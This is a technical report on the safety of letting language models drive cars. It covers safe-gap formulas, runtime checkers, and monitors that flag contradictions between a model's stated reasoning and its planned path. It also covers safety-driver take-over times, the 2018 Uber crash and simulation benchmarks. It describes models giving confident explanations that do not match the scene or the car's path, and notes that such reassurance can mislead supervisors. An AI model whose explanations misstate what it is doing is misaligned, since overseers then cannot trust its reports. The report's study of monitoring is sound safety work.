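- $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ is the least braking the rear car will then apply,
- $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ is the hardest braking to expect from the front car, and
- $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ means that a negative result counts as zero.

The first two terms together are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. When the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, the rear car must start braking within the response time $\rho$ and keep braking by at least $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped, it must not set off while the gap is too small. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that follows this rule never hits the car in front, provided the front car brakes no harder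 than expected and does not reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) states the same rule as a theorem for formal verification.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values. Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h. The rear car might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and will brake at 6, and the front car could brake at 8. The table gives the safe gap for a response time of half a second and for GPT-6 Astra's median delay of 4.9 seconds, with two variations.

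| Response time | Values above | Rear car holds its speed | Front car could stop instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 14 m | 11 m | 26 m |
| 4.9 s | 127 m | 72 m | 139 m |

With the longer response time, the rear car could reach 85 km/h before it began to brake. At 50 km/h, a car takes about nine seconds to cover a gap of 127 metres. In traffic, other cars would keep moving into the gap, and each one would force the rear car to brake again.

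As the last column shows, assuming harder braking by the front car covers more of what could happen, but the car behind has to leave more room. At the extreme, the rule treats every moving car as if it were standing still, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject because traffic could not flow normally.

The response time in the formula is that of whichever component applies the brakes. If an onboard checker can respond in half a second, a gap of 14 metres is enough, however slowly the language model responds. This is the best argument for putting a checker around a slow model, but it also means the model does nothing to prevent that collision.

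### Where the safety evidence has to come from

The formula assumes that the gap and the front car's speed are known, so the car has to measure them. Zheng and colleagues warn that if a pedestrian is missing from the system's representation of the scene, later reasoning can be formally correct and still wrong about the world. The checker therefore needs reliable sensors and perception software of its own. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recommend at least two independent subsystems that can each detect any given object.

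An assessor who asks why such a car will not hit a pedestrian will therefore receive evidence about how often the checker's sensors miss people, how quickly it responds and how reliably the brakes work. Little of it concerns the language model. Engineers must still show that a perception system works on the road, but adding a checker moves most of that work from the language model to a system they build and test for driving.

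Supporters of the design can reply that checking is much easier than driving, because a checker only has to establish whether something will be in the way, not choose a route or interpret a police officer's gestures. Lin and colleagues' checker averaged 0.033 seconds per decision, while GPT-4o took 5.56. At low speed, the sensing can be simple as well. With a response time of half a second and braking of 6 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 3.5 metres per second stops in 2.8 metres, so a sensor that reliably detects anything within about 3 metres would be enough to keep it from hitting stationary obstacles.

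This reply is convincing for car parks but much less so for roads. At 50 km/h the same car needs 23 metres to stop, and within that distance the checker has to distinguish a pedestrian who is about to cross from one who is waiting, or it will brake constantly. Lin and colleagues' 0.033 seconds also excludes perception, because the simulator supplied the position of every vehicle. In their timings, testing all 12 combinations of actions without the language model took less time than waiting for GPT-4o's answer. In ordinary traffic, a simple program that chose among the safe options might do as well as the language model.

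The model matters most in unusual situations, where a distance-based checker gives the least protection. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Scene Narration*, point out that such methods work on physical quantities and are not designed to detect a misunderstood direction or an imagined object. In Waymo's example of the burning vehicle, such a checker would approve the path through the clear lane. An assessor therefore needs direct evidence about the model's judgement in rare scenes.

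### The cost of false vetoes

A checker that blocked every command would prevent every collision the car could cause, but only by keeping the car from moving. In traffic, blocking a safe command can also be dangerous, because the car brakes for no reason and the driver behind may not expect it.

Lin and colleagues measured this trade-off in highway simulations, with 30 runs of six seconds in each of three traffic settings. DiLu, an earlier language-model driver, completed between 53 and 93 per cent of runs without a collision, depending on the setting. A checker that assumed other vehicles would hold their speed completed 73 to 83 per cent without a collision, so it did worse than DiLu in the lightest traffic. A checker that allowed for everything the other vehicles might do had no collisions. However, in the lightest traffic it obeyed the German rule against abrupt braking without reason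 in only 16 of 30 time steps on average, compared with 24 for DiLu.

When that checker also enforced traffic rules, the share of time steps spent on fail-safe actions rose from 4–8 per cent to about 26 per cent, and the car covered 16 to 25 per cent less distance. Part of the increase occurred because most test scenarios began with the car too close to the one in front.

Those simulations gave the checker perfect information. Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested checkers that had to judge from a camera image. They drew each planned path onto the image and asked one of two open vision-language models, Qwen3-VL or Cosmos-Reason2, whether following it for 2.5 seconds would cause a collision. Used as supplied, Qwen flagged 4.6 per cent of the colliding paths and Cosmos flagged 39.1 per cent.

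They then calibrated the monitors on labelled examples, aiming to miss no more than 10 per cent of colliding paths. Qwen flagged 89.6 per cent of these paths and Cosmos 88.4 per cent, but they also raised false alarms on 51.8 and 44.5 per cent of the safe paths. About one path in six in the test led to a collision, a far higher share than on real roads. If one path in a thousand were unsafe, the calibrated Qwen monitor would raise nearly 580 false alarms for each correct alarm. A car could not brake at every alarm, so a monitor like this is better suited to prompting a closer check by another sensor.

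The monitor in *Drive the Thoughts* looks for contradictions between the reasoning of NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 and its path. Of 150 explanations, 50 were unreliable, most of them because they made claims about the scene that the images did not support. The researchers removed these by hand, which would not be possible in a moving car. Nine of the remaining 100 paths were unsafe. The best version of the monitor, which used Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, flagged seven of the nine and raised 18 false alarms on the 91 safe paths. A simple rule that required a two-second gap to other road users flagged four and raised 33 false alarms.

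Most of the language models that served as judges were also too slow. Alpamayo can produce a new plan every tenth of a second, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 3.75 seconds to judge one and a small local model took 30.5 seconds. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that the time a monitor spends on its diagnosis may cause the collision it is meant to prevent. One judge, Jev 1.14, returns probabilities instead of text and needed about a tenth of a second. It flagged as many unsafe paths as Opus 5.5, but raised 38 false alarms.

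Waiting for two alarms in a row before responding can reduce false alarms. With the small local model as judge, this raised the share of alarms that correctly identified a contradiction from 58 to 88 per cent, but lowered the share of contradictions caught from 88 to 60 per cent. Whether to wait depends on what an alarm triggers. False alarms do little harm if the system only logs the plan for review, but they have to be rare if it brakes hard.

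Even a mild limit can do harm by interfering with a correct manoeuvre. Li, Zhang and colleagues put a Simplex monitor around the driving model LMDrive and ran it in simulation on 16 routes. The monitor's two rules, designed to detect turns in the wrong direction and a stuck car, never triggered, but the software around them also constantly restricted steering and throttle. When better descriptions of the scene prompted the model to take evasive action, these restrictions cut the manoeuvres short. The average driving score fell from 40.5 to 35.7, although the margins of error overlap slightly.

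A separate safety layer based on the time remaining before a collision caused a larger drop in the score, from 32.5 to 22.0. The car completed less of its routes and committed more serious or more frequent infractions. Assessors should therefore ask for results with the checker switched on, because a model and a checker that each performed well alone may perform badly together.

### Choosing a fallback

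When the checker takes control from the model, the car needs to end up somewhere safe. DrivingBench's software always brakes, which was reasonable in an empty car park. On a public road, a car that stops in its lane has reached a minimal risk condition only if it can stay there safely. Other vehicles may hit it on a motorway, in a tunnel or just beyond a blind bend, and a train may hit it on a level crossing. Stopping in front of a fire engine puts other people at risk even if nothing hits the car.

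On a motorway, it is often better to keep moving at first. Lin and colleagues suggest that the fail-safe trajectory can end with the car under a proven adaptive cruise controller, which keeps a safe distance behind the vehicle ahead. This gives the system time to find a place to stop, but it requires a reliable measurement of the distance ahead and some means of staying in the lane. To reach a hard shoulder, the car must also detect traffic beside and behind it, which the cameras on the DrivingBench Corolla could not do. Pulling over without the language model therefore requires a small purpose-built driving system.

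The fallback largely determines where the car can operate. If the only fallback is to brake, the operational design domain should include only places where a stationary car is safe, however well the model drives elsewhere. The fallback must also run entirely on board, since a lost connection to the model is one of the events it has to handle.

The fallback also has to start early enough to work. In the densest traffic that Lin and colleagues simulated, one run in 30 ended in a collision, even though the checker enforced traffic rules and often used the fail-safe action. The checker relied on the most likely movements of other vehicles, and by the time it intervened there may have been no safe action left. A stricter design lets the model continue only while a working escape plan exists. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues,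 2021) shows that checks made during operation can replace advance proof that the backup controller is safe. The backup could then be a neural network, which is hard to verify in advance. The checks still depend on accurate information about the surroundings.

Returning control to the model carries its own risk. In the traditional Simplex design, the backup keeps control permanently once it has taken over (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019, *Neural Simplex Architecture*). Li, Zhang and colleagues designed their monitor to hand control back after as little as one second. That would be too soon for a hosted general-purpose model, whose last camera frame may date from before the takeover. The model should first receive a new frame and send a command that passes the checks, which would take Astra about five seconds and Claude Fable 5.1 more than twenty. A car following traffic under adaptive cruise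 control can wait that long, but one that has stopped in its lane remains an obstacle the whole time.

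## Deciding what a safety driver can be relied on to catch

The DrivingBench Corolla had no checker that could detect a kerb and no fallback except braking. The safety driver made up for both, and ended all ten failed attempts by pressing the brake pedal.

### The operator's job in DrivingBench

Before each attempt, Ramabadran and colleagues lined up the car and its wheels with a fixed line in the lot. After the model sent its first command, the operator pressed the resume button on the steering wheel, because openpilot does not move a stationary car until someone presses it. He then kept a foot over the brake, with instructions to brake if the car left the course or was about to hit a kerb, an island or anything else, and he never had to steer.

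The conditions favoured the safety driver. The operators had built the system, so they knew its weaknesses and expected it to fail. It failed often enough to keep anyone alert. The eleven attempts lasted about 18 and a half minutes in total, so he braked roughly once every two minutes. The car's top speed ranged from 1.5 to 2.8 metres per second across the attempts.

### The same job at 50 km/h

To stop a car when something goes wrong, a safety driver has to notice the problem, decide to act, move a foot and wait for the brakes to work. The table is for an attentive driver whose foot is already over the pedal, with braking at 7 metres per second squared. The times for the first three stages are illustrative.

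| Stage | Time | Distance at 1.2 m/s | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 1.0 s | 1.2 m | 13.9 m |
| Deciding | 0.5 s | 0.6 m | 6.9 m |
| Moving the foot | 0.2 s | 0.2 m | 2.8 m |
| Braking to a stop | 0.2 s or 2.0 s | 0.1 m | 13.8 m |
| Total | | 2.1 m | 37.4 m |

Even in the fastest moment of the trial, at 2.8 metres per second, this driver would have stopped the car within about 5 metres.

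Steering errors leave less time than the table suggests. A Corolla in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has a margin $w$ of about 0.85 metres on each side. If the wheel turns wrongly and puts the car on a circle of radius $R$, the car reaches the edge of the lane after roughly

$$t = \frac{\sqrt{2Rw}}{v}.$$

If the radius is 100 metres, a gentle bend, that takes 11 seconds at 1.2 metres per second and 0.9 seconds at 50 km/h. At the higher speed, the driver in the table would still be noticing the problem. A safety driver at road speed can therefore catch many failures to brake for something visible well ahead, but may not have time to respond to a sudden steering error beside oncoming traffic.

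### How quickly people take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) provides the largest body of evidence on real response times. It combines 129 studies, with 4,556 participants and 520 average take-over times. Each time runs from an alert or a critical event until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button, so it covers the first three rows of the table above.

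The average take-over time was 2.72 seconds overall and 2.25 seconds in the most urgent situations. At 50 km/h with the same braking, 2.25 seconds gives a stopping distance of 45 metres. Individual averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, but the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers take longer when they have more time, so a long take-over time does not prove that they could not have responded faster.

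Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same study, which shows what causes the differences.

| Condition | Change in average take-over time | In DrivingBench |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a phone or similar device | +1.33 s | No |
| No alert | +0.58 s | Yes, the car gave no alert |
| Other traffic (few studies) | +0.49 s | No |
| Hands-free visual task | +0.29 s | Only if the driver watched the model's output |
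| Being able to anticipate the take-over (few studies) | −0.54 s | Yes |
| Second take-over instead of first | −1.00 s | Yes, after the first failure |

The missing alert matters most for a language model because a model that has misread a boundary sends its next command as usual, whereas a system that detects its own fault can sound a warning. Drivers' raw average response time was shorter without an alert (2.40 seconds) than with one (2.75 seconds), but this is probably because studies without alerts more often used lower levels of automation, where the drivers were already supposed to be watching the road.

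These figures are too high for a trained safety driver in some respects and too low in others. The participants had their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals, and many were doing something else, so a professional with a foot over the brake should be faster. But only five of the studies used a real car, and participants in an experiment usually know that something will happen. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, add that individuals may take much longer than the average, and that collisions are the outliers in the distribution. Conditions with a longer average also had a wider spread (a correlation of 0.82), so whatever slows the typical driver probably slows the slowest drivers even more.

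Newer work has not produced a more dependable single number. The review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) calculates an average of only 1.14 seconds from one earlier data set and warns that times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. In everyday driving, it is often unclear when to start timing. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) points out that many drivers of Level 2 cars intervene without any alert, so it measures their first action relative to the moment the system disengages. This measure shows how a take-over unfolds but not how long the driver failed to notice the hazard, which is what an assessor most needs to know. A quick response can also be unsafe, for example if the driver swerves into the next lane.

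### The 2018 crash in Tempe

All of these times apply only if the driver eventually looks. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test a self-driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's records, and the table follows its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

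| Time before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 71 km/h | Radar detects her; the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 s | 72 km/h | Lidar detects an unknown object; the system predicts that it will stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | 72 km/h | The classification changes to vehicle, then switches repeatedly between vehicle and unknown |
| 2.6 s | 72 km/h | The system classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path |
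| 1.5 s | 70 km/h | Unknown object, partly in the lane; the system plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 s | 70 km/h | Bicycle in the car's path; the system recognises an emergency and withholds braking for one second |
| 0.2 s | 65 km/h | An alert sounds as the system starts a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 63 km/h | The operator turns the steering wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the record of the pedestrian's earlier movement, so it could not determine that she was crossing. It also had no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second pause so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms. The operator was the only protection during that second, and the system did not alert her when the pause began.

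The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards where she had put it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it.

According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the woman and begin to respond. The lower figure reflects the shape of the road. The car left a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, and the driver then had to brake fully within 1.9 seconds to stop in time. The average take-over time in urgent situations is longer, at 2.25 seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. That seems right, but this was not an easy case even for someone watching the road.

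The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against inattention as contributing factors. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one to run more cars. The remaining operator also had to log events on a tablet, which meant looking away from the road. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. Uber had no safety division and no manager responsible only for the risks of testing.

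The company had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the company's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its emergency braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. An assessor of any converted car should ask whether the factory emergency braking stays on while the new controller drives.

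Uber's rule against phones was evidently not enough to keep operators watching a car that nearly always drove itself correctly. The operator in the Tempe crash set the phone in place before the trip began, but she was not the only one to break the rule. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's infrequent checks caught 18 operators violating its phone policy.

### Attention falls as the system improves

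People monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails, an effect psychologists call automation complacency. The NTSB cites evidence of it from simulated industrial plants, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. The supervisor of a more reliable system therefore tends to be less attentive and worse at detecting the failures that do occur.

The rate of failures that nobody catches is

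$$r = f \times m,$$

where $f$ is how often the system fails and $m$ is the share of failures the supervisor misses. Suppose a system fails once every 10 kilometres and its alert supervisor misses one failure in 1,000. A later version fails once every 1,000 kilometres, but its bored supervisor misses one in 10. In both cases one failure gets through every 10,000 kilometres. These numbers are invented, and a real improvement would not necessarily cancel out so neatly. They do show why a developer cannot carry over the supervisor's success rate from an early prototype to a later one.

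DrivingBench was at the easy end of this range. Its entire trial lasted about 19 minutes, which is how long the Uber system had been driving continuously before the crash. The Tempe operator had completed the same route 73 times, and the fleet about 50,000 times. If the next general-purpose model finishes the cone course every time, its safety driver will need more protection against inattention than the first trial's driver did.

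Drivers of cars already on sale face the same problem. In Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* (June 2026), Jessica Jermakian, head of vehicle research at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, said she saw no safety benefit in the institute's data from systems such as adaptive cruise control and lane centring. Front crash prevention, which acts only in an emergency, halves front-to-rear collisions. Inattention may explain the difference, though the two kinds of system also operate in different situations.

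### What changes when a language model drives

A language model is hard for a safety driver to supervise mainly because each command lasts for seconds. A conventional planner may correct a mistake a tenth of a second later. In DrivingBench, the typical gap between commands ranged from 10 seconds in Astra's first attempt to a minute in one of Fable's. The driver has to judge whether the current command will still be safe when it ends, and whether the model is about to replace it. Since the models in the trial rarely replaced a running command, a driver who waits for the model to correct itself will usually wait too long.

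It is also hard for the operator to tell where the car is about to go. The display showed each tool call as it happened, but few people can picture the path described by "30 per cent right at 1.2 metres per second for 12 seconds". Software could draw the predicted curve over the camera image. That would help the operator catch a misjudged turn, but it would not have revealed the speed overshoot in Sol's third attempt. The curve would also end where the command ends, because the model sends no plan beyond it.

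The car's behaviour can also change from one run to the next. Safety drivers learn a system's habits, such as how late it brakes, and use them to spot trouble. Astra drove much more slowly in its second attempt than in its first, although the software had not changed. In Fable's second attempt the car stood still 85 per cent of the time, so the operator spent long periods watching a stationary car that could pull away.

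Just before the safety driver stopped Fable's third attempt, the model described its command as a "gentle 30% right to follow the curve centered", although the car was about to run out of room to make the turn. An explanation like that sounds like a competent driver's, so someone who reads it may brake later than someone who only watches the road.

Reading also takes time. The prompt asked for about thirty words per command, which take seven or eight seconds to read at an ordinary speed. At 50 km/h the car covers roughly 100 metres in that time.

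Having somebody read the model's stated reasons could still help. Sol's mistake about the cone colours was plain from its stated reason, and the command was due to last 10 seconds, long enough at that speed for a second person to call out a warning. Ramabadran and colleagues did not measure whether the live display helped or distracted their operator. Until someone does, it is sensible for the driver to watch the road while a second crew member follows the commands and reasons. Only alarming reasons should influence the driver, who should never delay braking because a reason is reassuring.

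### What a supervision programme needs

The most detailed public guidance comes from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group whose best practice covers test drivers of Level 4 and 5 prototypes on public roads (AVSC, 2019). The last column of the table below adds what would be needed if a language model controlled the vehicle.

| Element | AVSC's recommendation | Addition for a language model |
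|---|---|---|
| Selection | Three years' licensed driving, no recent serious violations, a drug test, and interviews to find people who expect failures | A test with recorded runs in which the reasons sound right and the path is wrong |
| Training | Classroom, then a closed course with deliberate faults, then supervised driving on roads | Faults such as late commands, speed overshoot and a model that stops responding |
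| Crew | At least two people in early testing, with separate duties | The second person follows the commands and reasons |
| Shifts | A 15-minute break every two hours, adjusted to the conditions | Shorter spells if the car spends long periods waiting |
| Monitoring | Real-time warnings about attention, or regular review of recordings | A record of glances at the model's output |
| Briefing | Known limits and software changes before each trip | The exact model, prompt and application in use |

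AVSC concedes that no definitive research supports a particular shift limit for test drivers, and refers instead to the rules for pilots, lorry drivers and train crews. After the Tempe crash, Uber set a stricter limit of four hours per shift in the driver's seat, with a break after two. It also restored the second crew member and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds.

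Much of this practice went into J3018, SAE International's guidance for testing self-driving prototypes on public roads (December 2020, still the current version). Its rationale (SAE International, 2020) recommends pairing novices with experienced testers. It allows engineers to adjust the driving software during a test only after a qualified person has judged the change safe. For a language model, rewording the prompt should count as such an adjustment, because in DrivingBench the wording determined whether Astra would drive at all.

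J3018 covers prototypes of Levels 3 to 5 and excludes closed courses, so it did not apply to DrivingBench. It also excludes Level 1 and 2 features, so a developer who took a general-purpose model onto the road could avoid the guidance by calling the model driver assistance, on the grounds that a person supervises it. An assessor shouldn't accept that classification, because the guidance exists to deal with prototypes' unpredictable failures, and a model not trained to drive fails more unpredictably than most prototypes.

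The skills a safety driver needs also depend on the stage of development, according to SAE's view as reported in Gardner Web's *SAE Updates Standards for AV Test Drivers*. Early prototypes need frequent intervention, so quick reactions and good car control matter most. With mature prototypes, the hard part is staying alert through hours when nothing happens.

The programme also needs written criteria for when the driver should take over. Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not whenever the system misclassified something. That rule yields more data on how the system behaves, but it leaves the driver less time to react. A safer rule is based on the driver's response time. At 50 km/h, a driver who needs 2.25 seconds to respond should brake if the car is 45 metres from an obstacle and has not begun to slow. Some of those interventions will be unnecessary,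 because the model would have braked a moment later. Developers will be tempted to relax the rule for that reason, so the decision should not be made by someone who wants a longer run without interventions.

### Whether a supervised run tests the model or the pair

When a supervised car completes a route safely, it isn't obvious how much of the credit should go to the model. In Astra's successful attempt, there is strong evidence that the model deserves it. Astra chose every speed and steering setting, nobody braked or steered for it, and anyone can check this in the published recordings. The failures are also attributable to the model and the car, since the operator acted only at the very end.

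But the operator influenced the results more than this suggests. He let Astra's first attempt continue after the car had probably left its lane, and a stricter operator would have ended it earlier, with a lower score. Astra succeeded only on its second attempt, which it might not have had without a safety driver, because the car might have hit an island on the first and been too damaged to continue. His braking also prevented anyone from seeing what would have happened next. Some of the ten failures might have ended harmlessly when the command expired, so the ten interventions can't all be counted as prevented crashes.

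Astra's run is evidence that the model can complete the course. The absence of collisions is evidence about the model and safety driver together, and it applies only to similar arrangements, in which an expert who expects failure keeps a foot over the brake while the car moves at walking speed for a few minutes at a time. A company that wanted to sell a language model as a supervised driver would have to test it with its customers on journeys long enough for them to get bored, and record where they looked as well as what the car did.

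### Remote supervision

A developer might prefer to have one person watch several cars from an office. J3018 gives no advice on this, because SAE International considered that too little was published or known about remote test driving for even preliminary guidance. Sending video to the office and a brake command back to the car takes time. If this adds half a second, a car moving at 50 km/h travels another 7 metres.

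A lost connection is a more serious problem. If a remote supervisor had used the same phone hotspot as the model in DrivingBench, a single failure would have disconnected them both while the car kept carrying out the last command. A remote supervisor can reasonably authorise a stationary car to set off again or choose a way round a blocked road, but emergency braking has to come from a person or system in the car.

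## Testing in simulation and on closed courses

A safety driver will miss some failures, so a developer should find as many as possible where nobody can get hurt. Before a driving system drives in ordinary traffic, engineers usually test it on recorded scenes, in closed-loop simulation, on a closed course with staged hazards, and then on a few restricted roads. DrivingBench is a closed-course test, although nothing on its course moved except the car.

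### What each stage has to show

| Stage | What it tests | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded scenes | Whether the model notices hazards, and how long it takes | It finds every listed hazard in repeated runs, its answer changes when someone erases the hazard from the image, and its slowest answers fit the time budget |
| Closed-loop simulation | Whether it copes with the results of its own errors | No collision that an attentive driver could have avoided within the operational design domain, and an explanation for every other failure |
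| Closed course with staged hazards | Whether the simulated results hold for the real car, cameras and connection | No interventions in a number of runs fixed in advance, and results that match the simulator's predictions |
| Restricted roads | Whether the list of hazards left anything out | No new kind of hazard over a distance fixed in advance |

No standard sets these conditions for a general-purpose model, so they are only a suggested minimum. Before each stage begins, the developer should define what counts as a failure and fix the number of runs, because otherwise they may be tempted to stop after a lucky streak. If the car fails on the course where the simulator predicted success, the developer has to correct both the car and the simulator before going on.

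### How a test can reward the worse driver

The simplest test on recorded scenes compares the path a model plans with the path a person drove. The usual measure is the average displacement error, where a lower figure is better:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert p_i - h_i\rVert$$

Here $p_i$ is the planned position at one moment and $h_i$ is the person's position at the same moment.

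KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) gives an example where this measure favours a planner that leaves the road over one that stays in its lane. The recorded human driver travels at 100 km/h. The safe planner stays in the lane but slows to 70 km/h, so it falls 8.33 metres further behind the recording every second. Its error is 18.75 metres, which is consistent with averaging over eight points half a second apart ($8.33 \times 2.25$). The other planner keeps its speed but swerves 1.8 metres to the right and leaves the road. Its error is 0.90 metres, about a twentieth of the safe planner's.

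NAVSIM, a benchmark from some of the same researchers, instead simulates the planned path for a few seconds and scores safety, comfort and progress. A simplified version of its score gives the slower planner 0.70 and the swerving one zero. But the model plans only once per scene, so its errors have little time to build up. A later version adds images rendered from displaced positions to test whether a model can recover. NAVSIM also does not account for how long the model takes to plan.

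Most driving is uneventful, so a model can also score well on recorded scenes by predicting that the human driver will continue at the current speed. KE:SAI calls this the copycat problem. Such a model brakes too late when the car ahead slows down.

Bench2Drive tests a model on whole routes in CARLA, a simulator with computer-generated towns. The benchmark has 220 routes in 44 categories of scenario, according to *BLUE* (2026). *VLGA* (2026) lists the skills scored as merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and obeying traffic signs. The driving score multiplies route completion by a penalty factor for each mistake, such as 0.6 for a collision, so a car that hits something but finishes the route can score 60 out of 100. The success rate is more useful to an assessor because it counts only routes completed without a penalty.

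AlpaSim, NVIDIA's simulator, reconstructs scenes from recordings of real drives. At every step it renders new camera images from wherever the model has driven the car, as *OpenLongTail* (2026) explains. In the 2026 AlpaSim challenge, a run on the track that uses NVIDIA's own recordings scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays 4 metres from its route. Otherwise the score depends on progress. Entries must also fit within 16 gibibytes of graphics memory and aim for ten plans a second, so a slow model can't score well just by spending longer on each plan.

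*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that NAVSIM scores predict closed-loop driving poorly. Gao and colleagues ran several models on 433 AlpaSim scenes, including the driving model from openpilot, the program that carried out the DrivingBench commands. Among the models not trained in closed loop, openpilot's had the lowest listed NAVSIM score (82.0) but the highest AlpaSim score (0.377 out of 1), while DrivoR had the highest NAVSIM score (93.7) and scored 0.349 in AlpaSim. The comparison is not entirely fair, because openpilot's model ran with a rule-based speed controller that Gao and colleagues built for their own system.

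A closed-loop score can mislead too. In another simulator, HUGSIM, openpilot's model had the best collision score but completed only 22 per cent of its routes because it kept stalling. Any measure that counts only collisions would also favour a general-purpose model that is stationary most of the time, as Claude Fable 5.1 was in DrivingBench.

### How language-based models score now

Two benchmarks test general-purpose models in closed-loop simulation. *Bench2Drive-VL* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2026) covers three small models, and *DriveHierarchy* (2026) covers 15 open models, two of them specialised for driving. For vision-language-action models, the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives results for AutoVLA, and *alpamayo distillation*, a developer's notes on a smaller version of Alpamayo 1.5, gives results for Alpamayo 1.5 itself.

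| Test | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive-VL | Three general-purpose models with 2 to 4 billion parameters | Driving scores of 9 to 59 out of 100; success rate 0 or 20% |
| DriveHierarchy, 100 scenarios | 15 open models with 2 to 78 billion parameters | Best score 12.6 out of 100 |
| Bench2Drive | AutoVLA | Driving score 78.8; success rate 57.7% |
| AlpaSim, 433 scenes | AutoVLA | 0.185 out of 1; zero in 299 scenes |
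| AlpaSim, 32 other scenes | Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.706 out of 1; 75% passed |
| AlpaSim, 433 scenes | Lao Siji, adapted from openpilot's model, no language | 0.907 out of 1; zero in about 35 scenes |

The general-purpose models did badly, but they are far weaker than the ones that drove the Corolla. The table includes none of the four DrivingBench models, so these scores are a poor guide to how GPT-6 Astra would do in a simulator. All 15 models scored below 1 out of 100 in the DriveHierarchy scenarios that required a turn, which matches the real trial, where most DrivingBench attempts ended at the first turn.

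The interface also affects the scores. In Bench2Drive-VL, the model chooses a manoeuvre, such as changing lane, and a speed instruction, such as slowing down, and a conventional controller steers. If the model's answer contains no valid instruction, the car continues along its route at its current speed. The driving score therefore depends partly on the controller. DriveHierarchy's models had to choose the steering and target speed themselves, as in DrivingBench, which may help explain their lower scores.

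Jia and colleagues probably tested too few routes to settle whether step-by-step reasoning helps a model drive. Every success rate was either 0 or 20 per cent, which suggests that the test used very few routes, perhaps only five. They conclude that reasoning made the driving worse. The average driving score did fall from about 40 to 30, but mostly because of one model, Gemma, and three of the six combinations of model and input improved.

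Learning to answer questions about driving scenes gives a model some preparation for driving. In DriveHierarchy, models that were better at recognising objects and judging distances tended to drive better, with a rank correlation of 0.66. Training one model on its weakest types of question, with no driving practice, raised its driving score from 0.9 to 8.0 out of 100, which is still a failing score.

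AutoVLA's results differ so much between the two simulators that neither result is a safe basis for predicting its performance on a road. The two tests may have used differently trained versions, and AlpaSim's images were new to AutoVLA. Lao Siji had trained in AlpaSim, though not on the test scenes. Its success also depended on a rule outside the neural network that limits speed behind another vehicle. Without that rule, the number of scenes with a zero score rose from about 35 to 103. An assessor should therefore ask for results from the whole system that will run in the car.

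KE:SAI's 68-million-parameter model, which beat Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim, learned only by imitating human drivers. Its inputs are the car's speed and two front-camera images taken one second apart. It can also receive points 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead on the intended route, which resolve ambiguities such as which way to go at a fork. KE:SAI withheld those points in three-quarters of the final training examples so that the model would not simply follow them.

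Small differences between AlpaSim scores may be due to chance. Alpamayo 1.5 caused a collision in 3 of its 32 scenes and the smaller version in 4, with one run per scene. Three collisions in 32 runs are consistent with a true collision rate of anywhere from about 2 to 25 per cent.

### Deriving scenarios from the operational design domain

Benchmarks are useful for comparing models, but an assessor needs tests that match the planned use. Suppose a company wants a language model to move cars around a fenced depot in dry daylight at up to 10 km/h, among parked vans and people on foot. The engineers list what a car could encounter there and use the list and the hazard analysis to describe scenarios in words, such as "a person walks out from between two vans". They then give each scenario ranges of speed, distance and lighting, and choose specific values for each run.

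The number of combinations grows quickly as parameters are added. Six parameters with five values each give $5^6 = 15{,}625$ combinations. DriveHierarchy's closed-loop runs took about 12 minutes per scenario, so testing every combination once would take 130 days on one set-up. Repeating each test 59 times, to allow for variation in the model's commands, would take 21 years.

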